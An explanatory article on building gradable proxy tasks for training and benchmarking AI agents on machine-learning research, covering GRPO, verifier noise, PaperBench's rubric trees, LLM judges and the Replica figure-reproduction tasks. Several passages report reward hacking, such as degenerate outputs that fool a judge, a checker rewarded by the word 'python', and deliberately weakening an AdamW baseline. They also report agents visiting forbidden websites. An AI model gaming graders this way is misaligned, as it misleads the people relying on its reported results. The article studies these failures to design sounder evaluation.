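# Building checkable proxy tasks for open-ended machine-learning research

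## Why machine-learning research is hard to train on, and what a proxy task does about it

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of attempts more likely. Training depends on this score, called the reward. A program can score answers to a sum in a fraction of a second, millions of times over, because the sum has one right answer. Machine-learning research can't be scored this way, because researchers disagree about which work is good, and finding out whether a result holds up may take months and a lot of computing. People who want to train models on research, or test how well models do it, therefore use proxy tasks, which stand in for the research and which a grader can score.

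### Rewards that a program can check

The easy case is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open language models, introduced. Earlier methods trained a second neural network on human preferences and used its output as the reward. RLVR replaces that network with a fixed check, such as an answer key or a set of program tests, and the reward is usually 1 or 0. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) trained a model on mathematics, coding and logic problems, rewarding only correct answers and correct formatting. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

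A verifier is whatever turns an attempt into a score. The most dependable kind is the proof checker, a program such as Lean that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes proof checkers as sound and deterministic, so correctness doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, points out that Lean certifies only the formal statement, not that the statement expresses the intended problem. The survey cites an audit of five benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including vacuous and unprovable statements. But once a person repairs a faulty statement, the checker is right about every proof of it.

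Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, states the pattern as a rule of thumb: the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei calls a task verifiable when everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the score follows quality closely and ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Wei measures neither ease of training nor verifiability, so "proportional" is figurative. Wei also notes that some ideas, including many scientific hypotheses, are harder to check than to propose, as with a diet that can be described in a sentence but takes years to test.

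### One project, from question to verdict

Suppose a researcher asks whether a new optimizer helps small language models. An optimizer is the rule that turns a network's errors on each batch of text into changes to its weights. Most developers use AdamW, which scales the change to each weight separately. Muon, a newer optimizer, treats a layer's weights as a matrix and reshapes the whole update at once.

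No check exists for the choice of question. There are decent reasons to ask this one. For example, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) puts pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text, at over 95% of the cost of training the large model DeepSeek-V3. But to decide whether this question deserves the next few months more than another, researchers have to guess where the answer will lead.

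The researcher must then decide what "helps" means, because different comparisons can give different correct answers. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two optimizers on language models of 17.7 and 33.6 million weights and on small image models. Given equal data, Muon ended with a lower test loss (a smaller prediction error on data kept aside) in all 20 paired runs. Given equal time on the same chip, AdamW did better on both language models, by 3 to 7% on a measure of average loss over the run, because Muon's optimizer step took more than half of the training time.

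Planning also means choosing what to compare against, and Wen and colleagues found that much of the field had used a poorly tuned baseline. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Several of them used the same AdamW recipe as the baseline, and tuning only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. A careful reader of the plan could have spotted this fault, which no unit test would have detected.

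Unit tests are most useful when the researcher writes the code. A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code and compares its output with the expected output. Muon's central routine, for example, makes a matrix nearly orthogonal in five rounds of multiplication, and a test can run it on a known matrix and check the result almost instantly. But Ding and colleagues observe that such a test shows only that the code behaves as the test specifies, while research needs the scientific result that the paper claims.

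Running the experiment produces a number, the loss on a held-out test set, which is data kept from training and used only for the final grading. The number is objective, but getting it takes a lot of compute. Akhtar and colleagues tried 23 settings for each optimizer on each of four workloads, then made five full runs of each winning setting with different random seeds. Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten rivals on models of up to 1.2 billion weights. Stopping runs early to save compute does not work, because Wen and colleagues found that two optimizers can swap ranks late in training, as the learning rate falls.

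It is even less clear what the numbers mean for other models. In the runs by Wen and colleagues, the advantage of Muon and its relatives shrank from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion weights to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. A sequel, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), reported a 20–30% speedup for a modified Muon at the larger size, with a gap that grew as training went on. A grader in 2025 could reasonably have given the idea a lower mark than a grader in 2026.

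In practice, peer reviewers grade research, and their decisions are a slow, expensive and very noisy reward signal. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gave the same submissions to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the acceptance decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

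### What the training algorithm does with a score

A rough score might seem better than none. Whether it is depends on how the algorithm uses it. A widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each task the model makes several complete attempts, or rollouts (16 per question in DeepSeek-R1), and the verifier scores each one. The algorithm then works out how far each rollout's reward lies above or below the average of its group:

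A_i = (R_i − mean) / std

Here R_i is the reward of rollout i, the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards, and A_i is the group-relative advantage. Training makes the contents of a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction produces a larger change. Before GRPO, the usual method trained a second network, often as large as the first, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, so it doesn't need a second network.

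Four attempts at the optimizer project might earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. Subtracting the mean of 0.4 and dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.14 gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, so the model learns only from the best and worst attempts. Adding 0.3 to every reward would not change the advantages, because they depend only on the differences between rewards.

Now suppose all four rewards are 0.4. Every reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes no update. The same happens if all four attempts are perfect or all four fail completely. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that the update comes from the spread of rewards within a group, however many of the rollouts were wrong. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people about the business of building training tasks, and several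 said that a usable task needs a success rate of at least 2 to 3%. Most models would probably fall short of that on "Invent a better optimizer", scored as pass or fail.

Noise causes a different problem. Suppose the four attempts are equally good, each worth 0.4, but a noisy grader gives them 0.35, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.45. The standard deviation is now about 0.035, and the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, exactly as before. Because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, a grading error of 0.05 has as strong an effect on training as a real difference of 0.2. The errors fall on different attempts in each group, so their effects cancel over many groups.

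*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the condition under which a model learns from pass-or-fail rewards. The condition depends on J, the share of good attempts that the verifier passes minus the share of bad attempts that it passes. The expected gap in advantage between a good attempt and a bad one is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. If a verifier passes 70% of good attempts and 30% of bad ones, J is 0.4 and training works, but more slowly. If it passes half of each, J is 0 and the expected update is zero. If J is negative, the model gets worse. When a model was trained on Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards, its accuracy rose when J was above 0 and fell when J was below 0, as predicted.

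A model can still learn from a verifier that is often wrong, provided that the verifier's mistakes are random. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a model trained with rewards flipped on 40% of questions still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. This tolerance is not universal, since a different model collapsed at 30%. Errors that a model can learn to trigger can do more harm. In one of the studies they survey, a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.

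That is reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the work the score was meant to measure. If the reward in the optimizer project is the speedup over AdamW, a model can earn it by finding a better optimizer or by giving AdamW a bad learning rate, and the second is much easier.

### Four kinds of proxy

The simplest proxy task is a question paired with a verifier. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) generated 16,000 such pairs from puzzles, many of which are easier to check than to solve, as a Sudoku is. Proxies for research need more than a question and a verifier, so they are usually environments, which are packaged tasks with instructions, starting code, data, a compute budget and a scoring procedure. Where no fixed program can do the scoring, designers write a rubric, which is a list or tree of criteria, often weighted. A language model, called the judge, then grades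 the attempt against the rubric.

In a reproduction task, a model tries to obtain a published result again. Somebody has already chosen the question and found an answer, so the grader can compare the model's result with the published one. In the optimizer project, the model might receive the paper by Wen and colleagues with one graph blacked out, and have to redraw it by running smaller experiments. PaperBench is a benchmark of reproduction tasks built on whole papers.

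In a planning task, the model describes how it would test an idea, such as a new optimizer, but doesn't run the experiment. A judge checks whether the plan includes a well-tuned AdamW baseline, several model sizes and a comparison at the end of training. This takes little compute, but it doesn't show whether the plan would have worked.

Other tasks isolate a piece of research that an automatic test can score. For example, the model might get a training script and an hour on one chip, and its reward depends on the loss it reaches. These tasks come closest to having the properties Wei lists, but the designer has already decided what to improve and how to measure it.

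In a prediction task, a model forecasts the result of an experiment that has already been run. For example, it might be given two optimizers and a description of the set-up, and have to predict which optimizer reached the lower loss. One recorded result is enough to grade any number of forecasts, whereas grading a model's own proposals would mean running every experiment it proposes.

All four give up some construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its designers claim it measures, in return for easier grading. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) traces this trade-off among reproduction benchmarks. Some supply the original code and ask the agent to run it and answer questions. Others remove parts of a working implementation for the agent to fill in, and unit tests can often grade the result. The most faithful provide only the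 paper, so a judge has to grade the work. Kirgis and colleagues went further still with shadow evaluations, in which researchers grade an agent's answer to the question behind their own unpublished paper. Grading took experts days, so the study covered only two papers. Kirgis and colleagues argue that no metric leads an agent to the right hypotheses, to the evidence that would settle a question, or to the recognition that an approach has failed. The history of the optimizer claims supports their point about evidence, because a comparison with a badly tuned AdamW can pass every test of its code.

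Researchers disagree about how much optimization a judge can withstand before a model learns to exploit it. DeepSeek-AI kept neural reward models out of its reasoning training because it had seen them succumb to reward hacking, and Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge scored highly. Falck and colleagues suggest that fixed checks may be more vulnerable than judges, because a check written in advance stays the same while a judge that examines the whole attempt afterwards can respond to what the agent did. Their judge can rerun the agent's code, which the weaker judges could not, but they say the idea still needs testing.

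### Measuring a model and training one

An environment can be used to measure a model or to train it, and a proxy that is good enough for one purpose may fail at the other. A benchmark has to rank models correctly on average, and random errors partly cancel across its tasks. A task that every model fails is still useful in a benchmark because it shows a limit of those models, but it is useless for training until some attempt succeeds. Training also needs many tasks, and Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of building one at $200 to $2,000.

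The larger difference is that training changes the outputs the verifier has to grade. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. A judge that agreed well with experts before training may therefore agree much less by the end, and researchers can't detect that decline from a rising reward.

A training task need not look like research if the skill it teaches carries over to research. Skills do sometimes carry over between tasks. The model that He and colleagues trained on puzzles improved from 82.3% to 91.4% on a set of school mathematics problems, though its training included no mathematics data. But those problems, like the puzzles, have answer keys, and one founder told Barber and Denain that practice on mathematics does not transfer so well to other abilities. Only a test outside the proxy can show whether practice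 on it makes a model better at research.

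## Grading the reproduction of a paper with a tree of criteria

An attempt to reproduce a whole paper usually succeeds only in part. A model may rebuild the method correctly, run half of the experiments and match one result in ten. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark OpenAI published in April 2025, gives credit for each part separately. It splits the reproduction of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 small criteria, each of which a grader can mark as passed or failed.

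### From the paper to a fresh run

All 20 papers were chosen as Spotlight or Oral papers at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They span 12 topics, including reinforcement learning, robustness and probabilistic methods. The agent, a language model that can run commands and write files, receives the paper, an addendum with clarifications from the paper's authors, and instructions. In the 2025 tests, it also had one A10 graphics processor (GPU), internet access, $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's models and up to 12 hours to work.

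The agent doesn't see the criteria, so it has to work out from the paper which experiments matter. It also isn't allowed to use the authors' code or anyone else's reproduction, because Starace and colleagues wanted to test whether agents can build experiments from scratch. Another benchmark, CORE-Bench, has agents rerun code that authors have released. Each paper has a list of forbidden websites. A simple program searched the agents' logs for these addresses, and people reviewed the matches. They found violations in 10 of 646 runs and set those scores to zero.

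The agent submits a code repository with a script, `reproduce.sh`, that should run all the experiments from the beginning. Result files that the agent leaves behind don't count. The evaluators copy the repository to a fresh machine with an A10 GPU, run the script, and keep its log and output files. They allowed 12 hours for this, but the agents' scripts finished in 5.5 minutes on average, so most of them can't have included much training.

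### Three kinds of criteria

The criteria for a paper form a tree. The root is the requirement that the paper's core contributions have been reproduced. The next level lists the separate contributions, the level below that lists the parts of each, and so on down to the leaves. The designers kept dividing the criteria until an expert who knew the paper could check a leaf in under 15 minutes.

A code leaf passes if the source code appears to implement something correctly. An execution leaf passes if the script ran it, and a result leaf passes if the output agrees with a finding in the paper. For instance, one paper is about forecasting which examples a language model will forget when developers update it. One of its code leaves requires code that generates and grades predictions on a particular test set. An execution leaf requires that the script evaluated one forecasting method on every combination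 of model and dataset in a table. A result leaf requires that removing one term from the method lowers its average score in every setting. According to the agent's instructions, trends matter most and numbers need to match only within a reasonable margin.

Of the 8,316 leaves, 3,674 are about code, 4,076 about execution and 566 about results. The rubrics range from 69 leaves to 1,963, and 1,815 of the leaves in the longest are about execution. The final score is a plain average over papers, so the longest rubric counts no more than any other.

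Two research engineers drafted each rubric, and colleagues reviewed it over several rounds. One of the paper's original authors then corrected and approved it under a formal agreement. The whole process took several weeks per paper.

### How the points add up

A leaf scores 1 or 0. Every node above the leaves scores the weighted average of its children:

S = (w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + … + w_n s_n) / (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_n)

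Here s_i is the score of child i and w_i is its weight. The rubric's writers set each weight by hand according to the requirement's importance relative to its siblings, not its difficulty. The score at the root is the paper's replication score.

An imaginary rubric for a paper on Muon, the optimizer from the earlier example, covers the paper's two claims. The first, that Muon beats AdamW at one model size, has a weight of 2. The second, that Muon's advantage shrinks as models grow, has a weight of 1.

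| Claim (weight) | Leaf | Kind | Weight in its branch | Share of total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon beats AdamW (2) | Muon implemented | Code | 2 | 26.7% |
| | AdamW baseline implemented | Code | 1 | 13.3% |
| | Both optimizers run to the end | Execution | 1 | 13.3% |
| | Muon reaches the lower loss | Result | 1 | 13.3% |
| Advantage shrinks (1) | Training code for three sizes | Code | 2 | 16.7% |
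| | All three sizes run to the end | Execution | 1 | 8.3% |
| | Gap narrows with size | Result | 1 | 8.3% |

A leaf's share is its fraction of the branch multiplied by the branch's fraction of the whole. For the Muon code that is 2/5 × 2/3, or 26.7%.

Suppose an agent writes all the code and runs everything, but neither result matches the paper's. The first branch scores (2 + 1 + 1 + 0)/5 = 0.80, the second scores (2 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75, and the root scores (2 × 0.80 + 1 × 0.75)/3 = 0.78, so the agent gets 78% without reproducing either result. If it writes the same code and never runs it, it gets 57%. An agent that fully reproduces the first claim, including its result, and ignores the second gets 67%, which is less than the agent that ran everything but reproduced neither result.

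### Testing the judge

Grading one attempt took human experts tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues built a judge. For each leaf, a language model receives the paper, the requirement, some of the neighbouring requirements and the relevant files, and gives a score of 0 or 1. If the submission is too long, the model ranks the files by relevance and reads the top ten.

To test how reliable the judge was, the team made a second benchmark, JudgeEval, from partial reproductions of five papers. Some reproductions were written from scratch and others were adapted from the authors' code. People graded every leaf, and the team treated their grades as correct. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's passes that are correct with the share of deserved passes it awards. A perfect judge scores 1, and random marking scored 0.49.

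o1 scored 0.84 and cost about $830 per paper. The smaller o3-mini scored 0.83 for $66, so the team used it for the benchmark. They estimated that an expert would cost $1,200 per paper, assuming 12 hours at $100 an hour. At 83% accuracy, o3-mini misgrades roughly one leaf in six. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel over hundreds of leaves, but consistent leniency toward neat-looking code would not cancel.

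The judge was also least reliable on code leaves, where the agents of 2025 earned nearly all of their points. Its F1 score was 0.94 on result leaves, 0.82 on execution leaves and 0.72 on code leaves. That order makes sense, because comparing an output with a stated finding is easier than deciding whether code is correct by reading it.

Another gap is that the judge, when it grades a result leaf, receives the script, the log and the fresh output files but not the rest of the source code. The fresh run exposes results that an agent saved earlier, but it might not expose a program, called by the script, that writes the paper's numbers into a new file. The code and execution leaves should fail in that case, but the tree doesn't record which requirements depend on which, so the result leaf could still earn its points. Starace and colleagues suggest adding such dependencies to future rubrics. They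 also acknowledge that they can't rule out loopholes, and they leave testing with submissions written to fool the judge to future work. That may be acceptable for a benchmark, but a training algorithm would in effect search for such submissions, even if nobody intended it to.

Cost was another obstacle to training. A 12-hour run of o1 on one paper cost about $400. A single GRPO update on one paper, using a group of 16 rollouts, would have cost about $6,400 to run and more than $1,000 to grade.

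Starace and colleagues tried two ways of making evaluation cheaper. In the first, the judge graded whole branches at once instead of single leaves. On one submission this cut the cost of grading tenfold and made the grade only slightly less accurate, but they also saw cases where it worked badly. The second is a version of the benchmark, PaperBench Code-Dev, that drops the fresh run and grades only the code leaves. It needs no GPU, and grading costs about $10 per paper. o1 scored 43.4% on it, compared with 24.4% on the full benchmark under the same set-up. Its scores on the two versions correlated at 0.48, so the code score explains only about a quarter of the variation in the full score. They recommend Code-Dev only as a preliminary, noisy indication.

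### Agents and people in 2025

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best agent in the main test, with an average score of 21.0%. o1 followed with 13.2%, and four other models scored below 10%. Most of the models stopped early, with a message that they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve.

The team therefore changed the scaffold, which is the program around a model that supplies its tools and instructions. The new scaffold removed the option to stop and prompted the model to take one step at a time. o1's score rose to 24.4%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 16.1%, so which model scored higher depended on the scaffold.

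For comparison, the team recruited eight people who held or were working toward a PhD in machine learning. Three of them independently attempted each of four papers. They worked part-time with one GPU each, mostly an A10, and could use AI assistants but not the forbidden websites. After a week the team graded the attempts, and only the person with the best attempt at each paper continued, for up to four weeks in all. Hours in which an experiment ran unattended counted as working time.

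On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, against 26.6% for o1. o1 led at first because it wrote a lot of code in the first hour, but it hardly improved after that, and the people overtook it after about a day. The comparison somewhat favors the people, because it uses the best of three human attempts but an average for o1. The 15-point gap is also a rough estimate, since it comes from only three papers. The attempt on a fourth paper ended at 24 hours.

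| Attempt | Overall | Code leaves | Execution leaves | Result leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 papers | 21.0% | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1 with the second scaffold, 20 papers | 24.4% | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Best human attempts, 3 papers | 41.4% | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

Scores by kind of leaf are more informative than the totals. o1 reached 24.4% without matching any results, which is possible only if code leaves carry roughly half of the total weight. Even the experts earned under a tenth of the points for results after two days. So a 40% score on PaperBench mostly reflects code that looks right to a judge, and is weak evidence that the attempt reproduced the paper's findings.

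### Scores since then

All the models in that table are obsolete, but it's hard to find out how much better their successors are. *CLEAR* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the most complete figures from 2026, covering all 20 papers. The best score was 33.7%, from a scaffold called AiScientist running the open-weight model GLM-5. The team's own system, also called CLEAR, turns the paper being reproduced into a structured specification before any model writes code. It scored 29.9% with two Claude models and cost $7.91 per paper, compared with $12.20 for AiScientist.

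The scores of 21% and 34%, a year and a half apart, can't be compared directly because Liu and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the judge instead of o3-mini, gave the agents 24 hours instead of 12, and ran them on an A800, a much larger GPU. They also tested GLM-5 with the basic scaffold, and it scored 22.6%, barely more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had in 2025. GLM-5 may be hardly better at this work, or GPT-5.4 may be a stricter judge. Only regrading the old submissions with the new judge would show which. The scaffold that forces a model to keep going had nearly doubled o1's score, but it did not improve GLM-5's (22.4%) and cost eleven times as much as the basic one. None of the models compared was among the strongest available when the results appeared in November 2026.

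In later system cards, the documents that accompany its new models, OpenAI tested only the 10 papers that need less than 10 gigabytes of outside data, and switched off web browsing. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max set a new high among its models on this subset in November 2025, and GPT-5.2-Codex beat it a month later. These results aren't comparable to scores on all 20 papers, since papers that need little data may well be easier. By July 2026, PaperBench was missing from the self-improvement tests listed in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6. OpenAI said it wanted more realistic, end-to-end tasks for newer models, and that some older tests had become too easy or contained unsolvable problems. PaperBench was not among the tests it gave as examples.

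*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) argues that a score reflects the whole combination of model, scaffold, environment, stopping rule and grader. Its audit gave eight agent benchmarks an average of 0.38 out of 1 for disclosing these details. Changing the scaffold can reverse a ranking. *SA-Bench* (2026) grades how closely a reproduction's code matches the original paper. On one of its papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.208 to 0.136 under one scaffold and lost by 0.304 to 0.332 under another.

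### Partial credit and the choice of weights

Starace and colleagues considered a rubric made only of result leaves, since matching the results reproduces a paper by definition. They added the other leaves so that scores would rise gradually as agents improve. Partial credit matters even more for training, because practically every o1 rollout would have earned zero on a rubric of results alone, and a model learns nothing from a group of identical rewards. The drawback is that agents earn points for plausible code earlier than points for correct results, so training would probably improve the code first and might never get much further.

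*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 93 tasks in fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics, where agents have to operate specialized simulation software, and tested much stronger agents. It too reruns each submission from scratch and computes a weighted score. It also counts a task as completed if the agent scores above 90%. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, had an average score of 59.1% but completed only 13 of the 93 tasks, or 14%.

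The shortfall was mostly in the results. Across all ten agents, the average score was about 62% for building the model of the experiment and for running it, but 43% for the analysis that supports the claim. Good marks for code and execution were a poor sign that the reproduction had worked. Of the 304 attempts that scored at least 80% on both building and running, only 53 passed the 90% mark.

*PRBench* (2026), a benchmark of physics papers, is even stricter because a run succeeds only if it scores above 0.9 on every grading dimension. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that none of the agents tested on PRBench reproduced a paper end to end.

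The weights matter just as much, and they are subjective. If each result leaf in the Muon rubric had a weight of 4 instead of 1, the agent that ran everything and matched nothing would drop from 78% to 48%, falling behind the agent that fully reproduced one claim and ignored the other, which would stay at 67%. Starace and colleagues concede that many other rubrics for the same papers would be just as valid. As a safeguard, they had each paper's author help decide what was important. That makes the weights informed but not neutral, and a model trained on them would learn one particular set of priorities.

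### Expert hours, memory and the selection of papers

Each rubric took many tens of hours to write. At $100 an hour, that comes to several thousand dollars, well above the $200 to $2,000 that Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted for a training task. Starace and colleagues also found it hard to teach others to write rubrics of the quality they wanted. They found o1 excellent at summarizing papers but unable to write a reliable rubric from start to finish. Later training projects still rely on automatically written rubrics. Wu and colleagues reduced the work to about ten expert hours per task, partly by choosing one key experiment from each paper rather than the whole paper. Even so, their 93 tasks took more than 1,000 hours, and a training set would need far more tasks.

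The papers are public, and for almost all of them the authors' code is online. A model may therefore have seen the answer in training, which blocking websites cannot prevent. In 2025 the designers replied that the papers were too recent for this to affect the models they tested, though it might affect later ones. They added that the authors' code is often incomplete and never includes the required script. The first reply no longer holds, since models released in 2026 have very likely trained on text from after ICML 2024, but the second still partly holds. Wu and colleagues responded by publishing only 12 of their 93 tasks, which keeps the other rubrics and reference solutions private, though the papers are still public.

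The designers excluded pure theory, papers that needed several machines for training, papers that depended on closed models or new human data, and papers that left out too much detail. They also excluded papers whose authors were mostly commercial or otherwise hard to reach. Of the 42 authors they contacted, 20 agreed to help. These filters have practical reasons, and most are needed to make the tasks possible, but they leave fairly small-scale, well-described research that had already impressed reviewers. The designers defend the use of only 20 papers by noting that the rubrics test thousands of separate requirements. This defense is weaker than it sounds because the requirements within a paper depend on one another, so an agent that can't load the dataset loses hundreds of leaves at once.

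The most serious filter is that the set includes only ideas that worked, while real researchers spend much of their time on ideas that don't. The rubrics are also written as if the published finding is correct. If one of the optimizer papers with a badly tuned AdamW baseline were in the benchmark, the rubric would award points for finding its overstated speedup. An agent that tuned AdamW properly and found a smaller speedup would lose those points, despite running a better experiment than the original.

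## Training a model to reproduce figures from papers

PaperBench's 12-hour runs and hand-written rubrics make it too expensive for most training. In August 2026, Falck and colleagues at the company Inherent published Replica, a cheaper set of tasks in which an agent reproduces one figure instead of a whole paper and a language model writes the rubric. They trained a model called Faraday on Replica. Faraday has only 27 billion weights, but it outscored Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on these tasks.

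### One missing graph and one hour

Each task starts from a well-known paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that can read images, finds every graph of results and its caption, draws a box around the graph, and corrects the box if it is wrong. Software then deletes the graph from the file. People inspect every task and discard bad ones, such as those where part of the graph is still visible.

The 100 papers yielded 310 tasks, with a median of two per paper. The 242 training tasks come from machine-learning papers published between 1990 and 2026. The 68 test tasks come from papers that apply AI to other sciences, such as materials science and weather forecasting. The inspection was imperfect, since Falck and colleagues corrected the captions of 17% of the tasks shortly before training ended.

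The agent receives the paper with the graph removed, along with the graph's caption, internet access, and one-seventh of an H200 GPU for 60 minutes. It must submit a graph, the code that produced it, and a short write-up. It may not look up the original paper, use code derived from that paper, or draw the graph without running real experiments.

Many of the original experiments needed far more than an hour on a seventh of a GPU, so the agent has to scale them down by using a smaller model, fewer training steps or fewer repeats. A fixed test can't grade the scaled-down version. For example, Wen and colleagues found that Muon's advantage over AdamW shrinks as models grow. An agent with an hour might test this by comparing three models of up to 20 million weights. Nobody has published the correct numbers for that smaller experiment, so a program has nothing to check the agent's results against.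 A program that used the paper's numbers instead would fail an honest small experiment and pass a script that just draws the expected curve.

A fixed test also can't be used to distinguish sensible cuts to an experiment from bad ones, because that requires understanding the claim being tested. Leaving out one of the ten rival optimizers would hardly affect the claim about Muon. Using a single model size would save just as much compute, but it would remove the trend that the agent was supposed to reproduce.

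### A rubric written without sight of the graph

Claude Opus 4.7 writes a separate rubric for each task, following short instructions that Falck and colleagues wrote by hand. Claude reads the paper but doesn't see the missing graph, because they wanted the rubric to focus on the paper's claim rather than on details such as the range of an axis. The agent never sees the rubric, so it is harder for the agent to tailor its work to the grader.

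The judge gives each attempt a score between 0 and 1 on five dimensions, and the reward is their plain average:

- visual fidelity: how closely the new graph resembles the original
- claim reproduction: how well the result supports the paper's claim
- implementation fidelity: whether the code runs the experiment that the paper describes
- experimental effort: whether the agent made good use of its time and compute
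- scientific integrity: whether it followed the instructions and didn't cheat

One of the published rubrics is for a 2002 paper on LSTMs, an older kind of neural network with a memory cell. The paper's claim is that "peephole" connections, which let the network's gates read the memory cell, help the network learn precise timing. For implementation, an agent earns 0 if it trains only one kind of LSTM, with or without peepholes. It earns 0.5 if it builds both kinds but leaves the peephole connections off one of the three gates. It earns 1 if it builds both correctly and compares them over several time intervals, even with fewer repeats than in the paper.

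Unlike PaperBench's result leaves, this rubric can give an agent full marks for the claim when its result differs from the paper's because of the smaller scale, as long as the agent shows the comparison and states the caveat clearly. But the rubric still assumes that the paper is right. Falck and colleagues say they have mostly avoided false findings by choosing highly cited papers, and that a larger task set would need judges that can recognize a result that doesn't replicate.

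A drawback of hiding the graph from Claude is that Claude has to guess what it contains. In the LSTM rubric, Claude expected two curves, partly because another figure in the paper has two, and allowed only half marks for a graph with one. If the real graph had one curve, a faithful copy would lose marks unless the judge overruled the rubric.

The judge is GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It does see the original graph. It has ten minutes in the workspace of the agent it is judging, with the code, the history of changes and a full record of what that agent did, and it can rerun the code.

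### Noise in the judge's scores

GPT-5.5 doesn't always give the same attempt the same score. This matters for GRPO, which learns only from score differences between rollouts in a group. To measure this variation, Falck and colleagues took 16 groups of eight rollouts from the training run and scored every rollout eight times with the rubric judge and eight times with a baseline judge, which was the same model with a single general prompt for all tasks.

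They then worked out how much of the variation in a group came from noise. If the errors of separate judgments are independent, averaging m judgments divides the variance of the noise by m:

noise share = (N/m) / (D + N/m)

Here D is the variance of the real differences between rollouts and N is the variance of the noise in one judgment. If N and D are equal, noise makes up 50% of the variation with one judgment, 25% with three and 11% with eight. The baseline judge needed eight judgments to reach the noise share that the rubric judge reached with three, so its ratio of N to D was about 2.7 times as large.

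In the final stages of training, each rollout's score was the mean of three judgments. Each update covered ten tasks with eight rollouts apiece, so it required 240 judgments, which would have taken up to 40 hours if run one after another.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the judgments share. In a study covered by Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), eight models from different families reviewed 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences. Their combined reviews left out 33 to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had noted. The panel agreed with human ratings about as well as two or three human reviewers would. Three judgments from one model with one rubric probably share even more errors.

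### Dividing the credit among turns

A rollout has many turns, and in each one the model writes text or a command and receives a reply. Standard GRPO applies the same advantage to every token the model wrote, so a decision that ruined the experiment counts no more than a command that listed some files.

Falck and colleagues had the judge give every turn k a weight u_k for its part in the outcome. The software then rescales the weights:

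w_k = u_k × (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_K) / (u_1 n_1 + u_2 n_2 + … + u_K n_K)

Here n_k is the number of tokens in turn k, and K is the number of turns. Training multiplies the advantage of every token in turn k by w_k. The rescaling makes the sum of w_k n_k equal the total number of tokens, so the weights redistribute credit within a rollout without changing the total. The software averages the rescaled weights over the three judgments, which leaves that sum unchanged.

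Suppose a rollout has an advantage of 0.20 and four turns totaling 2,000 tokens. Multiplying the judge's weight for each turn by that turn's token count and adding the results gives 400, so the software multiplies each weight by 2,000/400 = 5.

| Turn | Tokens | Judge's weight | Rescaled weight | Advantage per token | Share of credit without weights | Share with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
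| Plans the experiment | 200 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 10% | 20% |
| Instructs the coding agent | 600 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 30% | 45% |
| Adjusts the graph's formatting | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 50% | 25% |
| Writes up the result | 200 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 10% | 10% |

Without the weights, half the credit would go to the formatting just because it took the most words. With an advantage of −0.20, the same weights would discourage the plan most strongly. The weights can't reverse the direction of training, so a good plan in a rollout that failed for another reason still becomes less likely, though only slightly if the judge gives it a low weight.

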